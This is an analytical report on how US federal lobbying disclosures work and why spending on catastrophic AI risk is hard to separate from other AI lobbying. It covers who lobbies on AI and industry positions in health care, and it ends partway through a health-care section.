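# Lobbying on catastrophic risk from AI compared with lobbying on other AI issues

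## How US lobbying is reported, and how money can be assigned to an issue

Lobbying is paid work to influence the decisions of public officials. In the United States, companies, trade associations, unions, universities and non-profits all lobby, and many more of them have lobbied on artificial intelligence since 2023. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who reported work on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Some of them work on copyright, the power supply of data centres or defence contracts, and a few work on the possibility that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control.

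Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider class of very large harms from advanced AI. It includes existential risk, mass-casualty misuse (such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon), and loss of human control that stops short of extinction. Tanglis and O'Grady report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Lobbyists also work on AI issues outside this report's definition of catastrophic risk, including job losses, biased software, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children.

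Any comparison of lobbying spending on these subjects has to start from the disclosures that federal law requires of lobbyists. Most of the difficulty comes from the fact that these disclosures give a total sum and a list of issues, but not the amount spent on each issue.

### What the law counts as lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 starts from the "lobbying contact", which the statute (in Justia's edition) defines as a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation; a federal rule, executive order or policy; the running of a federal programme, including contracts and permits; or a nominee who needs Senate confirmation. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President, the staff of the Executive Office and the political appointees at the top of departments, but not most career civil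 servants.

The client is whoever pays for the lobbying. Under the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, a company whose own employees lobby for it is its own client, and when a coalition hires a lobbyist, the client is the coalition, not its members.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), "lobbying activities" include contacts and any planning, research or other background work that is intended, at the time it is done, for use in contacts. For example, a memo that an analyst writes for next week's meeting with a senator's staff counts, but a policy paper written only for publication does not.

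A lobbyist is someone who makes more than one contact for a paying client and also spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for a client. One makes contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, and the other spends 25 percent but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, regardless of how much the client pays.

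Registration also depends on money thresholds, which the government adjusts for inflation every four years. Since January 1, 2025, a lobbying firm has had to register for a client only if it earns, or expects to earn, more than $3,500 from that client's lobbying in a quarter. For an organisation with in-house lobbyists (its own staff rather than a hired firm), the threshold is $16,000 in quarterly expenses. The earlier figures were $3,000 and $14,000, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). These thresholds are low for a technology company, but a small non-profit could spend close to $64,000 a year on its own lobbyists without appearing in the register.

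### The quarterly report, line by line

Each registrant files a lobbying report, form LD-2, within 20 days of the end of every quarter. A lobbying firm files one for each client, and an organisation with in-house lobbyists files one for itself. The table lists the main lines of the form, using as an example the report that Elevate Government Affairs (2025), a Washington lobbying firm, filed on its work for Microsoft in the first quarter of 2025.

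| Line | What the filer enters | Elevate's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registrant: the lobbying firm, or the organisation with in-house lobbyists | Elevate Government Affairs |
| 7 | Client | Microsoft |
| 8 | Year and quarter | 2025, first quarter |
| 12 | Income from the client (lobbying firms only) | $50,000 |
| 13 | Lobbying expenses (organisations with in-house lobbyists only) | Blank |
| 14 | Accounting method behind line 13 | Blank |
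| 15 | General issue code, with a separate page for each | Nine codes, among them telecommunications, environment and transportation |
| 16 | Specific issues, in free text | For the labour code: "Issues related to AI and the workforce" |
| 17 | Houses of Congress and federal agencies contacted | House and Senate; for transportation, also the department and two of its agencies |
| 18 | Lobbyists active on that issue | Six people across the report, five of them former congressional staff |
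| 19 | Interest of any foreign entity | None |

The amount on line 12 or 13 is a good-faith estimate. If it is below $5,000, the filer only ticks a box. If it is $5,000 or more, the filer rounds it to the nearest $10,000, so a firm with $5,700 of income reports $10,000. The rounding error is negligible for Microsoft, but for a small group it can be about half the reported amount. For example, a client that pays its firm $5,100 every quarter spends $20,400 a year, but the public record shows $40,000.

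Line 15 offers 79 issue codes. The U.S. House of Representatives keeps the list, which has codes for tobacco and trucking but none for AI. Tanglis and O'Grady found that filers who lobby on AI choose another code and mention AI in the free text on line 16, so readers can identify AI lobbying only from that text.

Filers have a lot of freedom with that text. The instructions for the line in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two* include "BE SPECIFIC" in capitals and rule out giving only a bill number or restating the issue code. Still, Elevate's whole entry under science and technology was "Issues related to artificial intelligence." Line 17 is no more precise. Filers name a chamber or an agency but never the office they visited, so the form does not show whether a lobbyist met a committee chair or a junior aide.

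The reported totals seem fairly sound. Each year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks a random sample of reports against lobbyists' own records. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), which drew on 101 reports, estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports and their issue codes for 87 percent. But the law does not ask GAO to look for organisations that failed to register, or to check whether filers reported all their lobbying. The audit is therefore good evidence that filers report their sums honestly, but it provides no evidence of how those sums divide among issues, because filers never have to divide them.

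### Bundling: one sum for many issues

Listing several issues under one sum is called bundling. Cain Hillier, then working at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, encountered bundling in *Feeling the Elephant* (2026) after downloading AI lobbying reports through the Senate's public data interface and sorting them by topic and type of client. The reports for large technology companies lobbying on "Safety and Risk" included one from West Front Strategies, a Washington firm, which Microsoft had paid $60,000 for work in the fourth quarter of 2024.

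The report has three sections. In one, West Front listed emerging technologies, AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, Section 230 (the law that shields websites from liability for what users post), privacy, and proposals on government surveillance. Another covers antitrust and competition policy, and the third covers two patent bills. Hillier's download had missed the antitrust and patent sections. None of the topics is AI safety, so even the report's place in the grid is doubtful.

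The amount Microsoft spent on AI is unknown, and could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full $60,000. Dividing the $60,000 equally among the three sections, and then dividing the technology section's $20,000 equally among its seven topics, gives AI about $2,900. Dividing the $60,000 equally among all ten topics, with the two patent bills counted separately, gives AI $6,000. The form gives no reason to prefer the first method.

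Some data sites still split amounts evenly. Congress.wiki's *Microsoft Corporation* page ranks issues by dividing each filing's amount equally among the issues it lists. This convention fills in a missing number, and its results depend on how people fill in the forms. The section-then-topic method assigns roughly $13,000 of Elevate's $50,000 to AI, several times the West Front figure, mostly because Elevate gave AI two sections of its own, each with a single short line. It is unknown whether Elevate's lobbyists spent any more time on AI than West Front's did.

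A better reason to distrust even splits is that a firm's fee can stay the same when the issues it lists change. The news organisation ProPublica has republished 27 consecutive reports by West Front for Microsoft, from the third quarter of 2017 to the first quarter of 2024. The firm earned $60,000 each quarter, but listed AI in only 11 of the reports. It listed three blocks of issues in the spring of 2018 and eight in the summer of 2022.

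This looks like a flat retainer. If so, Microsoft paid nothing extra to add AI to the list, and it may be impossible even in principle to say how much it paid for lobbying on AI. The lobbyists may well have worked hard on AI in some of those quarters and hardly at all in others, for the same fee.

### Counting the same money twice

An organisation with in-house lobbyists must report everything it spends on lobbying, including what it pays outside firms. The firms report the same payments as income. Microsoft's quarterly total should therefore already include the $60,000 it paid West Front, and adding the two reports would count that money twice.

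An example in the House of Representatives' guidance shows how much double counting and rounding can inflate a total. A trade association spends $10,000 on its own staff's lobbying and pays an outside firm $7,000. It reports the $17,000 total as $20,000 after rounding, and the firm reports its $7,000 as $10,000. Adding the two reports gives $30,000, although only $17,000 was spent.

Lobbying money that passes through a trade association can be reported up to three times. A registered company has to find out what share of its membership dues the association spends on lobbying and include that share in its own total. The association also reports the money, and if it passes the money on to a lobbying firm, the firm reports it again. This matters for AI because the developers belong to trade associations. Tanglis and O'Grady note that OpenAI and Anthropic are both members of the Data Center Coalition,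 which hires its own lobbyists.

Double counting is easy to avoid for a single client. If the client files its own report, the expense figure on line 13 is its total, and the outside firms' reports can be ignored. If it has no in-house lobbyists and so files nothing itself, its total is the sum of what the firms earned from it. For a whole industry, there is no reliable way to avoid double counting, because the reports do not show how much of a company's total went to trade association dues.

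### Methods A, B and C

The reporting method an organisation ticks on line 14 changes what the sum on line 13 means. Method A uses the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Method B is open to charities, which may report the amount they already declare to the tax authorities as spending to influence legislation. Companies and most trade associations may choose Method C, which is based on the part of the tax code that stops businesses from deducting lobbying costs.

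Unlike the Act's definition of lobbying, the tax definitions include lobbying of state governments and "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to press officials. A company using Method C may not subtract these items to report a purely federal figure. In slides for compliance training, Gross (2025) lists posts on X, Facebook and TikTok as grassroots activity that Method A leaves out. The tax definitions cover fewer executive branch officials than the Act does, though Gross notes that under Method C, contact with an official outside the Act's list still counts if it concerns legislation.

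Suppose a company and a charity both fight a state AI bill and both lobby Congress. If the company uses Method C and the charity Method A, the company's figure includes the state campaign and the charity's does not, so the gap between them looks wider than it is. If the company uses Method A and the charity Method B, the gap can look narrower than it is. A charity using Method B reports spending on legislation, so its total may leave out work on an agency's rules. An organisation that chooses the tax method must use it for a full calendar year but can change the year after, and its reported spending can then jump even if its lobbyists' work hasn't changed. Lobbying firms must report income under the Act's definitions, which is why Elevate left line 14 blank.

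### Why searching for "safety" fails

Lobbying reports have no code for AI and don't state how much was spent on each issue, so the obvious way to identify lobbying on a particular AI issue is to search the reports' free text for keywords. Hillier tried "safety" and found that it appears in lobbying on both protecting children from harmful content and misaligned AI (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend). A large technology company may well lobby on both.

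Microsoft's in-house filing for the third quarter of 2024, a *Lobbying Report* (2024) in the U.S. Senate's database, listed funding for the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests advanced models. The same report also listed "Online Child Safety and video gaming issues" and the Kids Online Safety Act. A search for "safety" finds all three and assigns the company's entire quarterly total to them. Searching the names of the issue codes as well produces more false matches, because one code is "Consumer Issues/Safety/Protection" and another, for the food industry, has "Safety" in brackets. A report on food labelling would then count as a hit.

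Hillier also searched for "preemption", the term for a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Nearly all the hits were about financial institutions, since preemption became a prominent AI issue only in mid-2025. Tanglis and O'Grady warn that any search for set phrases produces an undercount, citing the example of a filer who writes "energy infrastructure" to mean data centres. A lobbyist who cares about catastrophic risk but writes only the title of a bill is just as hard to find.

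Instead of adding up dollars, Tanglis and O'Grady counted the lobbyists and clients that reported lobbying on AI, so they didn't have to divide spending among issues. But this method counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year the same as one who worked on nothing else.

### The strict, broad and outer counts

No single figure for catastrophic-risk lobbying is defensible on data like these. It is more honest to use several counts whose errors are known.

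The strict count includes only lobbying whose report explicitly mentions catastrophic, extreme or existential risk, loss of control or superintelligence. In one engagement that began in 2023, which ProPublica also republishes, the lobbyists listed "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence" alongside a bill on labelling AI-generated content. Because even these reports can bundle issues, the sum on such a report is an upper limit on what the client spent on catastrophic risk. The count's bigger weakness is that it misses everyone who lobbies on the subject but describes it in more general terms.

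The broad count covers all the reported lobbying of catastrophic-risk groups, meaning non-profits whose stated main purpose is policy to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. It is based on who the client is, not on the wording of the report, so it includes these groups' reports that list only bill titles, along with their lobbying on other issues. It excludes companies, universities and general advocacy organisations that raise catastrophic risk among other concerns, so a company's report that named loss of control would be in the strict count but not the broad one. For most purposes the broad count is the most useful of the three, because a group's stated purpose is better evidence of what its lobbyists talk about than a line of boilerplate.

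The outer count is the broad count plus the lobbying of AI developers that list safety standards among their issues. It is meant as a high upper bound, because one line about standards brings in everything the developer spent on lobbying that quarter. Microsoft's report for the third quarter of 2024, for example, listed the AI Safety Institute alongside corporate tax, robocalls, satellite earth stations and funding for high-speed rail in the Pacific Northwest. The outer count also treats lobbying to weaken a safety standard the same as lobbying for one.

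### What the reports leave out

All three counts have the same gaps as the disclosures, and advertising is a large one. In another of the House guidance's examples, a corporation wants a bypass built and pays for advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives. It must report the cost of drawing up the plan, but not the cost of the advertising space. Under Method A, a national television campaign about AI could cost many times an organisation's lobbying budget and add very little to the amount reported on line 13.

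Lobbying reports also mostly omit published research, because it usually involves no planned contact with an official. They mostly omit fellowships in which a foundation or non-profit pays technical experts to work in congressional offices, because paying a salary is not a communication to an official. Under the guidance, a fellow who does the work of an employee in a member's office is a covered official, meaning one of the people lobbyists try to influence.

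Most state lobbying is missing as well. The federal figures include it only through the tax-code methods, which don't separate it from federal lobbying, and it is mainly recorded in the states' own disclosure systems. Some federal pressure also goes unreported because it is applied through unusual channels. Tanglis and O'Grady describe how data-centre companies work through the stakeholder process of PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market for 13 states and Washington, DC. None of that work is reported as lobbying.

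Election spending is reported separately from lobbying. Registrants and their lobbyists report certain political contributions, such as gifts of $200 or more to federal candidates and party committees, twice a year on another form, the LD-203. The big sums in elections go through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission, and LD-2 totals exclude their spending.

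## Who lobbies on AI in Washington

Most organisations that lobby on AI in Washington are not technology companies. In 2025 the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electricity companies, had 38 lobbyists who reported work on AI. Netflix had 30, and Walmart and the American Hospital Association had 28 each. These figures come from Tanglis and O'Grady's study for Public Citizen, the widest count of AI lobbyists in Washington.

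### Counting people and clients

Tanglis and O'Grady searched the House's lobbying reports for 2020 to 2025 and flagged any that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or systems, or data centres. They also searched for variant spellings and a few related terms, such as "large language model" and "facial recognition". Ninety percent of the lobbyists they found for 2025 had mentioned "artificial intelligence" or a variant of it.

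| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who lobbied on AI | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyist-client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 |
| People who mentioned data centres | 68 | 406 |

A lobbyist-client pair is one person working for one client, so someone who lobbies on AI for five clients counts as one person and five pairs. Nearly all the increase in pairs came from additional clients, since the average client had 5.5 AI lobbyists in 2022 and 6.0 in 2025.

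Many of those clients probably had lobbyists already and began to write "AI" on the form. The total number of federal lobbyists rose by about 1,000 between 2022 and 2025, while the number working on AI rose by about 2,200. Even if every additional lobbyist worked on AI, more than half of the growth in AI lobbyists must have come from existing jobs that took on the subject. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) that anyone who had lobbied on technology before had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

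Data centres are the fastest-growing part of AI lobbying. The number of lobbyists who mentioned them rose from 74 in 2023 to 153 in 2024 and 406 in 2025.

### Whom the lobbyists work for

Corporations and their trade groups account for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairs, or 82 percent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55 and Intuit, which makes tax software, 51. Amazon and Adobe had 48 each, Google and the Information Technology Industry Council (a trade association) 45 each, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, 44. All of the 30 organizations with the most AI lobbyists represent business, as do 91 of the top 100.

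Software companies make up 1,448 of the corporate pairs, about 29 percent. The industry classification that Tanglis and O'Grady used puts Meta and Google under media and entertainment. Counting them as software companies would raise the share only to 31 percent.

The other 18 percent includes unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind, so it can't all be counted as the safety side of the argument. An earlier study from 2024, Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, found only five non-corporate organisations among the 50 with the most AI lobbyists in 2023, and none of the five is a catastrophic-risk group. They were two hospitals (the Mayo Clinic and New York-Presbyterian), the union federation AFL-CIO, AARP, which represents older Americans, and the National Fair Housing Alliance.

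The corporate share in that earlier study was 85 percent, so it has fallen slightly. The number of non-corporate pairs roughly doubled, from about 500 in 2023 to 1,094 in 2025, but the number of corporate pairs grew by about 2,100 over the same period.

### Why OpenSecrets counts fewer organisations

OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, counted 774 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025, while Tanglis and O'Grady counted 1,024. The OpenSecrets analysis appears in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

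The search terms probably explain most of the gap. OpenSecrets counted reports that mention AI (it does not give its exact terms), so a company that lobbied only on power lines for data centres, or only on rules for driverless lorries, would be in Public Citizen's count but probably not in OpenSecrets'. Public Citizen's two studies give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The 2024 study found 566 clients for 2023, and the 2026 study, which added data centres to the search, found 594 for the same year. The difference is only 28, but by 2025 more than five times as many lobbyists were mentioning data centres, so the term could easily account for 100 or more of the missing 250.

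Autonomous vehicles mattered more in the past. OpenSecrets reports growth of 423 percent since 2020, which implies about 150 organisations that year, when Public Citizen counted 315. Public Citizen's count was more than twice as large as OpenSecrets' in 2020 but only a third larger in 2025. This narrowing would be expected if many early filers wrote "autonomous vehicles" or "facial recognition" and most filers now write "AI". However, Tanglis and O'Grady merged some subsidiaries with their parent companies, which lowers their total.

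OpenSecrets' narrower count is better for comparison with catastrophic-risk lobbying, because a utility that wants a faster grid connection is not debating how to govern AI. Public Citizen's count shows more clearly how much of the new lobbying concerns physical infrastructure.

According to OpenSecrets, lobbyists filed just over 3,500 reports that mentioned AI in 2025. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a database built on the official filings, lists 97,543 reports of all kinds for that year. So although about a quarter of all lobbyists mentioned AI at least once, only about one report in 28 did. For most of the lobbyists who work on AI, it is one subject among many.

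### What lobbying firms earn

In March 2026, the news and data service Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* that outside lobbying firms had earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That included a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than in the same quarter of 2024.

Bloomberg calculated the $130 million by adding up the full fee from every lobbying firm's report that contained one of its keywords. West Front's $60,000 a quarter from Microsoft would count in full whenever the report listed AI alongside the patent and privacy bills. The keyword list is also broad in places, including "robotics", "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses", though not "data centres".

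The figure is too small in other respects, because it leaves out the reports that organisations file on their own lobbying, which cover most of what the largest companies spend. It also leaves out advice that does not count as lobbying. For example, Forbes Tate Partners, one of the 20 firms with the most AI revenue in 2025, works on AI messaging for the defence company TurbineOne but has not registered to lobby for it, so those fees do not appear in lobbying reports. The $130 million is best read as an upper limit on one part of the market.

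LegiList puts the fees of all lobbying firms in 2025 at $2.81 billion, which makes Bloomberg's AI figure a little under 5 percent of the total. Estimates of AI lobbying can differ by a factor of ten depending on the method. Public Citizen's 2024 study cites an OpenSecrets estimate that the organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on lobbying that year, but that sum covers their in-house and outside lobbying on all issues. Bloomberg's totals imply that lobbying firms earned less than $90 million from AI-related contracts in the same year.

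Bloomberg's next figure was much higher. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported more than $53 million in AI-related revenue for the first quarter of 2026, 36 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025. That growth implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is inconsistent with Bloomberg's earlier description of the fourth quarter's $37.2 million as a record.

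The earlier figures are consistent with each other. Bloomberg reported almost $92 million for the first three quarters of 2025, and adding the fourth quarter gives $129 million. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) still used the $130 million figure in May 2026. So Bloomberg apparently changed its method, or at least its data, for the June article, which does not describe either. It may have used a longer keyword list.

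The two sets of figures do not form one series, so it would be wrong to report a jump of more than 40 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, or to compare four times $53 million with $130 million. The growth rates are more reliable than the levels, because Bloomberg presumably calculated each rate with a single method. The rates, 38 and 36 percent, suggest that revenue from contracts that mention AI was growing by more than a third a year.

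### In-house teams, outside firms and trade associations

The largest companies use their own lobbyists and also hire outside firms. Issue One, a non-profit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, paid for 111 of them and Meta for 86. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) also found that 31 of the 324 worked at outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

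Microsoft spent the most on outside AI lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. By Oprysko's account, it paid firms more than $772,000 for work disclosed in reports that mentioned AI, about a third of its nearly $2.4 million in total lobbying spending. Coretsu, a little-known startup that sells AI tools to the government, came second, paying five firms $610,000. More than 100 organisations hired lobbyists for the first time that quarter. Most of them probably paid far less; Lucid Bots, a drone maker, for example, paid its firm $30,000.

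No firm dominates. Mehlman Consulting earned the most from AI-related clients in that quarter, but its income of just over $2.5 million was less than 5 percent of the total. Its founder, Bruce Mehlman, is a former assistant secretary of commerce whose clients include IBM and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In December 2025 he sat in on a White House meeting where technology executives discussed AI exports with President Trump.

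Firms that lobby on AI mostly sell knowledge of how government works, and many of their lobbyists learned it while working in government. Tony Samp, who heads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper and has OpenAI as a client, was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus. His colleague Richard Burr chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Stewart Jeffries spent seven years as an antitrust lawyer for Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, then worked for Google, and now runs a small firm whose registered clients are Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber.

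Jeffries' career fits a pattern Bloomberg Government found, in which the lobbyists who earned the largest share of their revenue from AI in 2025 had previously worked for the House Judiciary Committee. The committee handles copyright, competition and liability, which attract both AI companies and clients who want protection from them. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside firms more than Apple, Anthropic or the chipmaker AMD did. The "corporate interests" that account for 82 percent of lobbyist-client pairs therefore have differing aims.

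One firm can also serve clients with very different aims. Holland & Knight represents both Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, and the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry.

Companies also lobby through trade associations. Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM all belong to the Business Software Alliance, which has its own lobbyists. In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil, Duke Energy and others founded the AI Infrastructure Coalition, with a former senator and a former member of the House as co-chairs. By February 2026 it had not appeared in any lobbying report, but the older Data Center Coalition had. Its hired lobbyists pressed the White House and other agencies on data centres in 2025, according to Tanglis and O'Grady.

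Nearly all of these lobbyists lobby Congress, and many also lobby the White House. In a 2024 study, Public Citizen counted 323 lobbyists who contacted the White House about AI in the first quarter of 2023 and 931 in the fourth, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Over the whole year, nearly twice as many lobbyists contacted the White House as contacted the Commerce Department, which ranked second in the executive branch.

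### Meetings that ask for no vote

A lot of AI lobbying is explaining the technology to Congress. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described lobbyists going from office to office with slides and briefing papers. Craig Albright, the Business Software Alliance's chief lobbyist, called this "the primary thing that we do" and said that members of Congress "want to be educated."

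Varun Krovi, then head of government relations at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group that works on catastrophic risk, said such meetings build trust because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill." When a bill comes up, the staff already know whom to call. Both sides use the method, but the industry can use it far more often. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared academics' efforts to be heard with trying to explain something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

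According to the AP, most AI lobbyists in 2024 mainly wanted to persuade Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States should not copy the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers and lobbyists told the AP that the campaign had succeeded, citing the lack of movement on AI legislation. This is weak evidence that the lobbying worked, because lobbyists gain from taking credit for inaction, and Congress leaves most bills unpassed whether or not anyone lobbies against them.

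The disclosure rules also cover these meetings poorly. A general briefing on how a language model works may not qualify as a lobbying contact, although it could influence a vote a year later. If the same lobbyist also discusses a bill, the briefing may count, but it is unlikely to appear in the lobbyist's disclosure report.

By 2026 more people wanted AI explained to them, and on a wider range of subjects. Albright told Axios in January that congressional offices were asking how AI affects financial services and farm software. Oprysko found that many of the organisations hiring lobbyists for the first time had no particular bill in mind. Some wanted introductions to officials who buy software for the government, and others paid to hear early about rules that might affect them. The totals for AI lobbying therefore include a good deal of selling and monitoring, and treating all of that lobbying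 as pressure for or against regulation would be misleading.

### What the largest technology companies report

The biggest sums belong to companies that lobbied heavily long before AI became their main subject.

| Company | Total for 2025 | Recent quarter | Total for that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Third quarter of 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | First quarter of 2026 | $4.4 million |
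| Alphabet | $16.62 million | Second quarter of 2026 | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | Second quarter of 2026 | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | Second quarter of 2026 | $1.25 million |

The 2025 totals for Meta, Amazon and Nvidia come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg and reports that Meta spent more than any other company in any industry. The totals for Alphabet and Microsoft come from Issue One, as reported by Raw Story. Meta's quarterly figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), Amazon's from *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026), and the other three from Issue One.

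Sources differ on Alphabet's lobbying spending. Bloomberg reports $13.10 million for 2025, about $3.5 million less than Issue One. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) also gives lower figures than Issue One for the second quarter of 2026, with $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft. Axios seems to quote each company's main report, while Issue One probably adds reports by other parts of the group.

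Nvidia's third-quarter spending is available only in combined figures, which disagree. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the totals in Issue One's analysis add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees of outside firms to company totals that already included them. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), a report by the Albanian news site 24 ore, gives nearly $6 million for the third quarter and describes it as a record for each company. This figure is more plausible and would put Nvidia above the $1.9 million it spent in the third quarter of 2025.

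These totals cover everything the companies lobby on. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency. The staffing figures also suggest that AI is only part of the companies' lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady found 55 Meta lobbyists and 45 Google lobbyists who mentioned AI at any point in 2025. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 86 lobbyists for Meta and 88 for Alphabet in the first quarter of 2026.

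The biggest budgets haven't grown much either. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026. Meta, at least, seems to have shifted existing lobbying money to AI more than it has added new money. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) describes the same shift across the industry, where debates about AI, national security and infrastructure had overtaken the old fights over social media and privacy. But it adds that the White House's desire to see the leading AI companies succeed had largely displaced discussion of how to regulate their most advanced models.

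## Health care and defence: what industries lobby for on AI

Hospitals, insurers and weapons makers had large lobbying budgets long before AI became an issue in Washington, and many now lobby on AI too. According to an OpenSecrets analysis republished by Truthout, the number of health-care clients lobbying on AI rose by 64 percent from 2023 to 2024, compared with 96 percent in finance, insurance and real estate and 44 percent across all industries.

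These figures count clients that mentioned AI in at least one report, not the money they spent. For a hospital association, AI may appear in only two entries out of ninety. Shield AI makes software that flies military aircraft without a pilot, so nearly everything its lobbyists discuss is AI, regardless of what they write on the form. Health-care clients' lobbying totals therefore greatly overstate their lobbying on AI. In defence, some small totals are almost entirely for AI, and some very large ones include an unknown amount of it.

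### Insurers' use of AI to refuse care

The sharpest dispute about AI in health care is over prior authorization, the requirement that an insurer approve certain treatments before a doctor provides them. Insurers increasingly use AI to assess these requests. The American Medical Association, in *AMA adds more to its game plan to fix prior authorization*, asks that insurers base any use of AI for this purpose on evidence-based clinical guidelines. It also wants a clinician from the right specialty, with no incentive to deny care, to review every denial in which AI played a part. A report by the association's board warned that insurers' growing use of AI risks "accelerating inappropriate denials".

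The association, which represents doctors, lobbied Congress on the issue. Its lobbying report for the second quarter of 2026, in the U.S. Senate's database, lists "AI use in prior authorization" and a draft bill on denials by Medicare Advantage organisations. These organisations are private insurers that run plans within Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people.

AHIP (2026), the insurers' main trade association, reported spending $3.01 million in the same quarter. Its list of well over 100 bills includes the Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act. The form has no space for a client's position, so the report doesn't show whether AHIP supports or opposes the bill. Adding the doctors' and insurers' spending together as "health lobbying on AI" would probably combine money from opposing sides.

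AHIP describes the bill as limiting WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which contractors use AI, alongside clinicians, to review requests for certain treatments. The American Hospital Association, the American Medical Association and the device maker Medtronic also listed WISeR in their reports. None of the three mentioned AI in that entry, so a keyword search for AI would miss three of the industry's more concrete examples of AI lobbying.

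Insurers and hospitals agree on some of this. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Healthcare lobbying 2025*, hospitals favour the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, which would set standards for prior authorization and make insurers report how often they approve and deny requests. CVS Health and Humana, which both sell Medicare Advantage plans, also support it because it would move requests from paper to electronic form. AHIP's chief executive, Mike Tuffin, said, "Ban the fax machines." Software can assess electronic requests more easily, so the bill matters for AI even when a lobbyist lists only its title.

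### Payment, software rules and health records

Device makers mainly want Medicare to pay for AI. Medtronic's lobbying report for the fourth quarter of 2025, also in the U.S. Senate's database, lists "Medicare coverage and payment of AI and digital health technologies" and names the Health Tech Investment Act. AHIP's report describes the same bill as providing Medicare coverage for algorithm-based services.

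Medicare pays for care by category, and an AI program that reads scans doesn't always fit into one, so a hospital that buys the program may get no extra payment for using it. *Medicare Policy at the Crossroads*, a report for the device makers' trade association AdvaMed, argues that the agency running Medicare already has the flexibility to cover such products under current law. The industry can therefore both ask Congress for a new law and ask the agency to interpret current law more favorably. Doctors also want to be paid, and the American Medical Association listed "Payment for AI services within health care".

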